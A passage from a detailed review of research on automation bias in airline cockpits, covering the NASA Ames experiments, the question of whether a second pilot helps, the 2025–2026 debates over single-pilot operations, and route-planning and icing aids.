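Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argued that problems like these are breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation. They rejected the explanation they had heard from designers, that the equipment "performed as designed" and the pilots had behaved erratically, as well as the idea that there was simply too much automation. They thought surprises were most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot has an incomplete idea of how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also observed that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, not the displays. The flight mode annunciator may have shown the right mode all along, but by the time the aircraft flies through its target altitude, there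 may be little room left to recover.

One objection is that the FMA showed the right mode and reading it is part of the pilot's job. Some evidence supports this. When Hutchins and colleagues asked pilots whether they always consulted the FMA to determine the mode, several answered no and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, examined voluntary incident reports and found that many failures to carry out a required action came from inattention caused by distraction or competing tasks. But Alexander also recommended feedback that would catch a pilot's attention when an action did not match its purpose, so this evidence doesn't show that only the pilot was at fault.

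Accident reports rarely show whether a pilot misread the flight mode annunciator (FMA) or never looked at it, but an experiment could. If the same pilots flew the same descent with two versions of the display, and made fewer errors with one without looking at it more often, the problem would be the feedback. If pilots who had been shown to read the FMA still made errors, telling them to read it would be useless. Researchers would need to record where pilots looked, which eye-tracking studies later did. The distribution of errors would also help, because careless pilots should do badly in many situations, while a badly designed function should cause errors among careful and careless pilots alike.

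On that last test, the existing results support Woods and Sarter. Their pilots did well on routine tasks and badly on particular functions, and in the study by Mauro and colleagues success depended heavily on the scenario. But either poor design or poor training could explain both results. A pilot who was never taught how the autothrottle behaves below 64 knots could make a mistake without being lazy or having a bad display. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one group thoroughly on the existing system and see how many of the errors remained.

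### The 1996 FAA report

After Nagoya, the FAA convened a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA, the European aviation authorities and US universities. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), treated the crash as an example of a problem not limited to any one manufacturer, aircraft type, airline or region. Woods and Sarter took part, so the report is not independent support for their position.

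According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, the team found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it worked. Pilots also disagreed widely about which modes suited which phase of flight, and about whether to use the automation or switch it off in unusual situations. The report criticised training on modern cockpit equipment and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design.

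The team made 51 recommendations, according to a British minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1997). Several of those listed by the trade publication FlightGlobal placed responsibility on manufacturers and regulators. The team wanted the FAA to evaluate each new flight deck for its tendency to induce errors before certifying it, and to update its standards for autopilots. It called for a review of the standards for displaying information and warnings, and for manufacturers to make human-factors engineering a core discipline of cockpit design. It also wanted the FAA to review minimum training standards and check whether existing pilot training still suited modern aircraft.

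In passages quoted by Learmount, the team acknowledged the economic pressures against safety changes "when there is not a strong tie to an accident", and warned that without prompt action the weaknesses it had found could lead to more accidents. Ten years later, Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that the FAA's advisory committee and an industry safety team had begun a study to update the report. The two groups acknowledged improvements in design and training but said that problems persisted.

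## The NASA Ames experiments on false alerts and silent failures, 1992 to 1999

In the early 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center began to compare how professional crews handled the same simulated fault with different amounts of automation. The automation was only a checklist on a screen.

### A checklist that ticks itself

Crews use checklists on normal flights and in emergencies to make sure they have not missed a step. Misuse of checklists had played a part in several accidents in the late 1980s. Unlike a paper checklist, an electronic one can show which items a crew has skipped. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested two electronic versions alongside paper. One required the crew to acknowledge every item by hand, while the other sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically. Twelve crews from one large airline flew a routine trip of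 four short legs. Degani and Palmer found evidence of a possible drawback to a checklist that does all the monitoring for the crew.

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported on a simulated engine emergency, again with two electronic checklists and a paper one. The best evidence on what the crews faced is Kathleen Mosier's later account in *Myths of Expert Decision Making and Automated Decision Aids*, which retells the scenario from the captain's seat. In it, a twin-engine airliner takes off from San Francisco after a report of birds near the end of the runway. As it climbs, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly and goes out. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and the electronic checklist for a fire in the left engine opens by itself. Its steps include shutting the engine down. The gauges show the left engine weakening for a few moments and then recovering.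 The right engine is deteriorating rapidly, but no message or checklist appears for it. The crew has to get back to the airport.

Of the crews with the self-marking checklist, 75% shut down an engine, against 25% of those with paper. These crews followed the message and the checklist and shut down the left engine, which was recovering, so they had to fly back on the one that was failing. With both engines damaged and the runway close by, keeping both running was probably safer than shutting down either one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the error as shutting down "an engine", which can suggest that nothing was wrong with the aircraft. Research reviews usually call it shutting down the wrong engine, which can suggest that the crew mixed up left and right.

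This was a commission error because the gauges contradicted the instruction, though not a clear-cut one. The left engine had faltered and its fire handle had lit up, so a cautious captain could have worried that a fire would return.

The percentages also come from very few crews. The engine emergency appears to be from the same experiment as Degani and Palmer's four-leg trip. If its twelve crews were split evenly among the three checklists, each group had four crews, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. Even if the checklist made no difference and four of those eight crews would have shut the engine down with any list, chance would put at least three of those four in the self-marking group about a quarter of the time. The result justified a larger experiment, but writers who quote the two percentages without the number of crews make it sound much firmer than it is.

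Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who carried out steps from memory with crews who read them from the list. They concluded that acting from memory and trusting what the checklist shows about the aircraft's state both make a procedure more automatic and discourage crews from gathering information. Acting from memory involves no computer, so a pilot who has drilled the steps for an engine fire until they need no thought may skip the gauges on any aircraft, old or new. That possibility makes the later experiments with false fire messages harder to interpret.

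Mosier then studied real incidents with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Korte. Mosier, Skitka and Korte (1994) reviewed reports that pilots had sent to NASA's confidential reporting scheme. In 77% of the incidents where they suspected overreliance on automation, they also found a probable lapse in vigilance. The link is plausible, but the two judgments were hardly independent, since a crew's failure to monitor something often leads an analyst to suspect overreliance. The figure also lacks the most important comparison, which is how often crews fail to monitor when they are not relying on automation.

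### Three silent failures and a false fire

The experiment that made automation bias a standard topic in aviation psychology appeared in 1998. Mosier and colleagues recruited pilots who flew glass-cockpit airliners and planted four failures in their simulated flights. Aviation Today adds that they flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to a Boeing 747-400's. It was a part-task simulation, and each pilot worked alone. (Later experiments put two pilots in the cockpit.)

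Three of the failures were silent, meaning that no alert announced them. The automation did not load a new altitude that air traffic control had assigned, the aircraft did not make a heading change it was supposed to make, and the automation loaded the wrong radio frequency. Pilots could catch each failure by comparing the instruction with the displays. Missing one was an omission error, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

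The 55% average combines failures with very different consequences. An aircraft that stays at its old altitude may be in the path of another one, and the pilot may get no further cue until a controller calls or TCAS sounds. A wrong frequency usually becomes obvious within a minute, because nobody answers. A busy pilot could reasonably check the altitude and leave the frequency unchecked, so the average does not directly measure danger.

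The fourth failure was a false engine-fire message on the crew alerting system. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire, and those indicators did not support the message. Every pilot shut the engine down, although Aviation Today says "virtually all" did. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

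### Remembering signs that were not there

When the pilots explained their decision, 67% remembered at least one further sign of fire, although there had been none. Mosier and her co-authors called this phantom memory.

Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, later explained it as a tendency to see what one expects to see. A real engine fire usually produces several indications together, and an experienced pilot knows the pattern. When one indication appears, the pilot may fill in the rest. On this account, a pilot who acted on a single message believed at the time that there was more evidence.

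But the memory could also have formed later. A pilot who has just shut down an engine and believes that one message is not enough reason to do so has a motive to recall a second. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the interviews, because in either case the pilot would sincerely report something false. Eye-tracking could at least have identified the pilots who never looked at the engine instruments.

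Whichever explanation is right, phantom memory is a problem for research that relies on incident reports. If two thirds of pilots who follow a false alert later remember confirming it, many of them will report that they checked it properly. Incident reports would then undercount commission errors, and researchers could not detect the undercount from the reports alone.

### Accountability and experience

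The 1998 experiment also tested accountability as a possible remedy. Social psychologists had found that people often think more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions to someone else. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable they made the pilots for their performance, but this had no significant effect.

When the researchers reanalysed the data afterwards, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their own performance, and for how they worked with the automation, were more likely than the other pilots to double-check it against other cues and made fewer errors. The same four researchers had already proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). The result reported there also concerned people who perceived themselves as accountable.

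The finding on accountability instructions is stronger than the finding on felt accountability. The researchers controlled who got the instructions, so the lack of an effect is fairly direct evidence that instructions of that kind do little for airline pilots. They did not control who felt accountable, so the link between that feeling and fewer errors could have other explanations. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as answerable for the outcome. A pilot who has just caught two failures may also be readier to claim responsibility than one who suspects he missed something. Every pilot, including those who felt most accountable, shut down a healthy engine after the false fire alert, so the difference in errors must come from the silent failures.

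Among the professional pilots in this study, those with more experience tended more strongly towards automation bias, according to the 2012 report by Mosier and colleagues. They explain this by the kind of judgment that experience improves. A veteran can look out of the window and sense when to start descending because the view resembles thousands of earlier ones. This sort of recognition does not help with digital displays, where a single character can be wrong on a screen that otherwise looks exactly as it should. A pilot can find that error only by reading the screen.

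The explanation is reasonable, but a correlation within one group of volunteers cannot establish it. Pilots with more hours are also older, and they may have learned to fly on different equipment. They had probably also seen many more correct alerts, which would give them better reason to trust the next one.

### Students with and without the aid

All the pilots in the 1998 experiment had the automation. Some would presumably have missed an altitude or a heading without it, but nobody could say how many. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared performance with and without automation, though they tested students rather than pilots. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

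Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. Each sat at a desktop computer running NASA software that simulates some of a pilot's tasks. The students used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also pressed a red or blue button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when the pointer on a gauge entered a red zone. If a student did nothing, the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds.

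Each student practised for ten minutes and then flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid normally announced each event and recommended a response. On six events it gave no prompt, and on six others it gave a wrong one. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
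|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, and those without it missed 3%. (The discussion in Skitka's report lists accuracy with the aid as 65% on these events, but her average is 59%.) Both groups faced the same events on the same screen, so the aid caused the difference.

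The wrong prompts caused more errors. On average, the students followed about two in three of them, even though they knew that the gauge was right and that the prompts might be wrong. Nearly half of the students followed at least five of the six, and only one followed none. Unlike the pilots, these students had no flying habits and no training in emergencies.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall score. With it, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. At the same error rates, the aid would stop improving the score only once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which was true in the students' task but is not in an airliner. A crew would accept many small slips to avoid shutting down a good engine. The experiment therefore does not support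 removing automated aids in general, but it does give a reason to look closely at how an aid behaves in the few situations where an error would be very serious.

The 3% figure is probably too low as an estimate of how often people without an aid would handle such events badly. The students without the aid responded to 97% of the six critical events but got only 82% of the ordinary ones right. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because any response to a critical event, right or wrong, counted as noticing it, while an ordinary event required the correct response. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between the groups.

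The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated how often its instructions were correct by a similar margin. The aid also did not seem to lighten their work. They found the task as difficult as the other group did, reported the same effort, and were no better at tracking.

Students who believed that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints, or that following it made them more accurate, made more errors. In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka attributed the errors partly to a liking for shortcuts. The same article compares sharing a task with a computer to working in a group, where people tend to put in less effort than they would alone. This comparison fits the students' answers about responsibility. Students who thought the aid often gave bad instructions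 followed fewer of them, but they may simply have lowered their opinion of the aid after catching its mistakes.

### Fire training or automation bias?

The most quoted result in this research is that every pilot acted on a false engine fire message. The result comes from one kind of event, and an engine fire is an unusual choice for measuring whether pilots think before they act.

For most faults, the crew reads a checklist, but for a few they must begin from memory because delay could be dangerous. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a brief from a safety consultancy, lists engine fire, failure or severe damage among the most common of these emergencies, usually with one to three steps to memorise. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* notes that airline pilots typically study such steps only before a proficiency check, every six or twelve months. Pilots therefore practise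 responding to a fire message mainly in simulators, which is also where the Ames pilots saw one. In training, the message usually means that the instructor has simulated a fire.

Obeying the message could also have been sensible. If leaving a burning engine running is much worse than shutting down a healthy one, a pilot who weighed all the evidence correctly might shut the engine down even when a fire was unlikely. If it is fifty times as bad, for example, shutting down is the better choice whenever the chance of a real fire is above about 2%. The five missing signs should have made a pilot doubt the message, but perhaps not enough to put the chance below 2%. The real ratio of harms depends on the aircraft, the phase of flight and the state of the other engines.

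The pilots' own answers count against this defence. They said that in this situation it was safer not to shut the engine down, so they did not accept the trade-off that would have justified their action. Most of them also remembered evidence that did not exist, which is unlikely if they had knowingly acted on a single message because fires are urgent. The questionnaire is imperfect evidence because pilots answered it at leisure, after the researchers had told them about the five other indicators. They may have given the answer they thought a good pilot should give, though that would still show that they knew the rule and did not apply it.

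A stronger objection is that the experiment shows pilots acted on a false warning without adequate confirmation, but not that they did so because a computer gave it. A group without automation would not settle this, since a pilot with no message and normal gauges has no reason to touch the engine. The useful comparison would be with a false warning from another source, such as a cabin crew member who reports flames. If pilots shut down the engine just as readily, the cause would be their fire training or their trust in warnings generally. Researchers could also have replaced the fire with a false message about something less urgent, such as low oil pressure, and seen whether pilots checked the gauge. The students' results suggest that many would still act on the message, because the students followed wrong prompts about events with no urgency beyond a ten-second limit. But the students were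 new to their gauges, while pilots have years of practice in reading theirs.

The silent failures are better evidence of automation bias in pilots than the more famous fire. Pilots have no memorised drill for ignoring an altitude display, so fire training cannot explain why they missed so many of the failures. But there was no control group, and pilots who set altitudes and frequencies by hand also make mistakes, so some of the 55% would have occurred anyway. The student experiment shows that an aid can cause such misses and that the effect can be large, but its size in airline pilots was not measured. The 1992 checklist experiment compared crews with and without automation on their response to a misleading instruction, but no experiment in the series did so for silent failures.

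## Whether a second pilot helps, 1998 to 2026

The airline pilots in the 1998 Ames experiment worked without the second pilot they would have had on a real flight, and they missed about 55% of the silent failures. If two pilots each miss 55% of such failures independently, the pair will miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). The second pilot would then prevent nearly half of the omission errors.

By the same calculation, a second pilot would not help with the false engine fire, because every pilot flying alone shut the engine down. A crew could do better only if discussing the message led one pilot to check the gauges.

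### Why both pilots may miss the same failure

The 30% figure holds only if the two pilots' misses are unrelated, and in a cockpit they probably are not, partly because some failures are harder to spot than others. Suppose pilots miss 25% of wrong altitudes, 55% of missed turns and 85% of wrong radio frequencies. The average is still 55%, but a crew would miss about 36% of these failures even if neither pilot influenced the other, because both tend to miss the wrong frequency.

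Both pilots also depend on the same automation, so if the alerting system fails to go off, neither gets a warning. Because they divide the work, one may be programming a new route while the other talks to a controller, and for a minute or two nobody is comparing the altitude with the clearance.

A partner's presence can also change how closely each person monitors. In *Automation*, Skitka described research with conflicting implications. People often perform better when others are present, and the psychologist Robert Zajonc explained this by arguing that the presence of others strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. Skitka reasoned that people assigned to monitor are inclined to monitor, so a partner should make them more vigilant. But if they are actually inclined to wait for the computer to alert them, Zajonc's theory predicts that a partner would make them less vigilant.

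The opposing evidence concerned social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Harkins and Szymanski found that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as when they worked alone. A much smaller effect would cancel the benefit of a second pilot. If knowing that a colleague is watching raises each pilot's miss rate from 55% to 74%, the pair will miss 55%, the same as one pilot did alone.

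Finally, the calculation counts a failure as caught once either pilot notices it. In practice, the pilot who notices has to speak up and the other has to listen, which may be harder when a first officer is alerting a captain.

### Pairs of students

Skitka and her colleagues tested the effect of a partner on 144 undergraduates, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used the desktop simulation from their earlier student experiment, but gave everyone the automated aid. Over four trials, the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong prompts.

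The researchers randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the pilot and the other the co-pilot. The pilot kept the moving circle centred and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for spotting events but also had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

The students received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's prompts against the gauges and map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every prompt.

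Skitka (2000) reported in *Automation bias and errors* that participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong prompts. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

The experiment found no difference between pairs and individuals, but it could have missed a small benefit from a second pilot. If pairs had performed like two independent observers, the overall average of 1.85 omission errors would imply about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for pairs. Given how widely the scores varied, 48 pairs and 48 individuals were almost certainly enough to detect a gap of that size, but they could easily have missed a gap of half an error.

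Rank cannot explain the result, because the co-pilots were fellow students who had drawn the other role. The arithmetic may explain some of it, since a co-pilot multiplying 47 by 36 is not watching a gauge. The pairs had also had only five minutes of practice and, unlike airline crews, had not been drilled in calling out deviations. The experiment is good evidence that adding a second person is not enough by itself, but much weaker evidence about two people with years of training in checking each other.

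Of the remedies, only training about the errors themselves had a clear effect. The "Verify" label had no measurable effect. Students trained about the errors followed 2.59 wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. The students trained about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong prompts.

None of the training reduced omission errors. When a prompt is missing, people have nothing to react to, whereas even a wrong prompt gives them a chance to remember the training and look at the gauge. The "Verify" label was also unlikely to help with omissions, because it appeared only with a prompt.

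Published accounts conflict on whether the training reduced omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract reports that it did, but this is probably a mistake. *Automation* gives the averages and the statistical test for commission errors, and Skitka confirmed in the journal article that omission errors did not fall.

### Airline crews

Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell ran a parallel study at NASA Ames with professional airline crews in a simulator. "Aircrews and Automation Bias: The Advantages of Teamwork?" (2001) reported that automation bias persisted in two-pilot crews. When the crews faced a false engine fire, pilots again remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Training about automation bias, the one remedy that had worked on students, had no effect on these crews, and neither did a prompt to verify.

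This study cannot show how much the second pilot contributed because, as *Automation* notes, the Ames simulation had no matching group of pilots flying alone. The researchers could compare the crews' errors with those of the solo pilots from the 1998 experiment, but these were different pilots on a different occasion. No study in the Ames series directly compared airline crews with solo airline pilots on the same events.

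A direct comparison would be simple. Researchers would randomly assign pilots to fly alone or in crews and give everyone the same failures. They could then pair the solo pilots' records to form imaginary crews and count the failures that neither pilot in each pair caught. If real crews missed more failures than the imaginary ones, working together would be making pilots less watchful or less willing to speak. If real crews missed fewer, the pilots would be helping each other in some way beyond adding a second observer. Airline pilots' time is expensive, which may be why the Ames team tested only crews.

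Without that experiment, the findings show only that a second pilot does not eliminate automation bias, and that a partner had no detectable effect on it in students. It is unknown whether a trained colleague would reduce the share of silent failures that go unnoticed from 55% to 50% or to 30%, a difference that would matter a great deal to an airline.

### Captain and first officer

Unlike the student pairs, an airline crew has a designated leader. Fabre (2018), in *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, observed that researchers had studied stress, workload, attention and communication among pilots but overlooked the social relations between them.

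Putting the senior pilot in the monitoring role removes one reason for silence, but it does not guarantee a challenge. The usual worry is that a first officer will not challenge a captain, which fits the 1978 accident at Rochester, where the first officer omitted the required calls. On SAS Flight 901, however, the captain said too little, although he had the authority to stop the approach.

Rank may matter most when the automation has issued a message. Once a captain has read out a fire warning and called for the engine to be shut down, a first officer with doubts has to dispute both the captain's decision and the warning. When the automation fails silently, a first officer who notices a wrong altitude can mention it before anyone has committed to a decision. If this is right, deference would do more to stop crews from correcting commission errors than omission errors. The Ames experiments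 did not test this idea, which would require varying which pilot sees the contrary evidence.

### Leaving one pilot alone in cruise

The value of the second pilot became a practical question when aircraft manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about flying large airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. European rules require two pilots on any jet airliner. EASA examined two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), which might follow, one pilot would fly from departure to arrival. Either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

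Dutch and German aerospace researchers did much of the work for EASA, through a literature review, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) report the results in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Pilots already spend short periods alone, for example when a colleague takes a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, but a solo segment under eMCO would last two hours or more. The autopilot would be on throughout, so the remaining pilot would do almost nothing but monitor, a task people did badly in the Ames experiments.

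The researchers called cross-checking a cornerstone of flying with a crew. An aircraft system might check some predictable tasks, such as whether an entry is plausible, but they found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's check on every task and decision. A pilot flying alone would have to check his or her own work, and people are bad at finding mistakes they have just made.

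In an A350 simulator experiment, a pilot who was alone when a passenger fell ill chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together using FORDEC, a standard sequence that runs from gathering facts to checking the outcome. Almost all participants said they were concerned about the lack of monitoring and cross-checking during the solo segments.

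A single error cannot show how often solo pilots choose badly, and full crews choose wrong airports too. This crew found the error with the help of a returning pilot who had taken no part in the original choice and had no reason to defend it. That pilot's judgment may have been more independent than that of a colleague who had been present throughout, hearing the same calls and forming the same plan. Airlines could perhaps get some of this benefit with both pilots in their seats by having one assess the options before hearing the other's choice.

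Rutten and colleagues thought that detecting a failure that triggers no alert would depend on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. Alertness was a problem in the other experiment, in an A320 simulator, where pilots reported boredom throughout the solo segment and 80% of crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

A second pilot called back from rest may be too groggy to help fully at first, since this sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The proposed procedure therefore kept the returning pilot out of decisions for a fixed period. Most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty following it, and they thought it particularly unrealistic to expect a captain woken for an emergency to stay out of decisions.

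One result from the A320 experiment was more favorable to the idea. Crews who had just cut short a solo segment handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, even though one pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. These crews did say they found it hard to resume working as a team. The sample was small, and because the returning pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire started, the experiment did not test a fire that breaks out while one pilot is asleep.

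A second pilot also notices when the other falls ill. In an older simulation that the researchers cite, this took 90 seconds on average when the signs were subtle. The researchers found no instrument that could detect illness as well as a human. EASA had already warned airlines in a safety bulletin that an aircraft can fly unmonitored for a long time if the only pilot in the cockpit becomes incapacitated.

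The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could demonstrate that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots. They did not conclude that it would be more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of several planned systems, including those for monitoring the pilot's health, so they could not judge how well these would work. But those who want the change bear the burden of proof, and they would have difficulty even stating the target for cross-checking. To show that a machine checks as well as a second pilot, they would first need to know how much a second pilot catches, which the Ames experiments did not measure.

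### Positions in 2026

EASA set aside the idea of smaller crews but did not reject it permanently. The agency had signalled this outcome months earlier in its safety plan, according to AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA now wants to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's performance and alertness, and to gather experience with it on flights with two pilots. The agency would reconsider smaller crews only if the technology proves its worth on those flights. This order makes sense for automation bias, because regulators could see whether crews start to rely on the new monitoring system before anyone removes the second pilot.

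Manufacturers, most prominently Airbus, have argued that the automation in today's airliners is already good enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, given additional systems, procedures and training. In July 2025, after EASA's announcement, AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

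Pilot unions oppose reducing the crew below two pilots. The largest, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), insists on at least two qualified and rested pilots on the flight deck at all times, according to Francis (2025), in *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck*. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told the assembly of the UN's aviation agency that automation can add protection for two pilots but cannot replace one. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined their campaign, bringing in unions of cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argued for keeping two pilots because they check each other's work, share the load when something goes wrong, and can take over for each other if one is incapacitated.

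Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but these interests do not determine whether their arguments are right. The last of Ambrosi's reasons is the easiest to defend, since an unconscious pilot cannot fly. The experiments on automation bias bear on the first reason, but support it less than the campaign implies. They do not support the manufacturers' case either, because a second pilot who catches only some of the automation's failures is still better than no second pilot, unless something else catches as many.

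For over forty years, the FAA allowed pilots with special training to fly alone in certain Cessna Citations certified for two pilots. It ended these exemptions in September 2026, after finding that many training providers had broken the conditions. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) also cited 18 years of accidents, in which Citations certified for two pilots but flown by one had about twice the accident rate of other Cessna jets flown by one. Because both groups were flown by one pilot, these figures don't directly show whether a second pilot helps.

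Every aircraft in that comparison had a solo pilot, so the comparison does not show what a second pilot would have prevented. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft rather than per hour flown, and some of the pilots had not received the training the exemption required. The figures are a reason to worry about flying those jets alone, but even for them the FAA has not made a final decision. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* that a month later the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to permit single-pilot flights. One possibility is a supplemental type certificate, by which the FAA approves a change to an existing aircraft design.

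## Systems that recommend an action, 1994 to 2026

Crew alerting systems mainly announce faults. Other aids advise pilots what to do about a problem, such as which way to fly around a storm, how to keep an iced-up aircraft from stalling, or which airport to divert to.

### Reports and recommendations

Some aids report a state, such as "ice on the tailplane," and leave the response to the pilots. Others display a recommended action, such as raising the nose and retracting the flaps. This saves time, but a pilot who acts on the recommendation may never consider whether the diagnosis behind it was right.

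A system that reports a fault without recommending an action can also leave a crew unsure what to do. Mosier and colleagues describe American Airlines Flight 1400, an MD-82 climbing out of St. Louis in September 2007. A light showed that an engine's starter valve was stuck open. The pilots were not sure what the light meant and did not open the checklist for it. A few moments later the fire alarm sounded for that engine, apparently surprising the first officer, who had not known that an open starter valve could cause a fire. A system that displayed the right checklist might have helped. But such a system can also lead crews into a mistake, as in the 1992 Ames experiment, where most crews using the self-marking checklist followed it and shut down a recovering engine.

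TCAS also recommends actions, but pilots are required to follow them, whereas they are expected to judge the advice from the aids for routes, icing and diversions.

### A route between two storms

In *Design of a System for Cooperative Problem-Solving En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a tool for changing a route in flight, and varied how much of the planning the computer did. Each pilot worked alone at two screens, one with a weather map and the other with the fuel, times and turbulence for each route. Ten pilots could only sketch routes by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, as soon as the case opened, the computer displayed a route chosen to avoid all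 turbulence and rain. These pilots could still change the limits or sketch their own route.

The researchers designed one of the four cases so that the program would suggest a bad route. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had thunderstorms ahead, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The program's suggested route went east, between two severe storms that might merge and very close to the forecast position of another. The program treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the program produced a more sensible route to the west.

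| Version of the tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Computer route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer route shown automatically | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues concluded that the design had induced 40% of the pilots to choose a poor plan. That is too strong, because one pilot in ten chose the same route with no suggestion. The groups were also small. If the automatic suggestion had no effect, and five of the twenty pilots in the top and bottom rows would have gone east anyway, at least four of those five would be in the automatic group by chance about 15% of the time.

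The pilots' reasoning is more informative than the count. Most of those who saw the automatic route did not simply accept it. Several also worked out the western route, but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

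Layton and colleagues reasonably considered "overreliance" too shallow a label for this. The pilots had enough information and looked for more, but they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion, so they accepted it by default. This is still automation bias, because the definition covers how people weigh information as well as how they seek it. But a reminder to check the advice would probably not have helped these pilots, who were already checking it.

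On two of the other flights, the computer affected the pilots' choices without leading them into a bad plan. On a flight from Portland, nine of the ten pilots in each computer-assisted group took the computer's route around the north of a storm. Six of the ten who sketched stayed farther away from it. To draw the route, they had to zoom in on the point where it could turn south, and this showed them how close the storm would be. Both routes were acceptable. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten who sketched went south of the storm, into headwinds that added eight minutes and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three of the pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. With the computer's help, 19 of 20 went north. Removing the suggestions would have protected a few pilots in one case and made others less efficient in another.

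As a remedy, Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare the routes. They warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

Pilots usually have several minutes to choose a route, but only seconds to respond when the aircraft is about to stall. When ice is the cause, the right response depends on where it has formed. If the wing stalls, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. The tailplane normally pushes the tail down, so if it stalls, the nose drops, and the pilot should pull back and retract the flaps. Following the procedure for the wrong surface makes the stall worse. Pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit, yet 93% of 386 regional airline pilots in a survey from the early 2000s said they detected ice mainly by looking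 for it.

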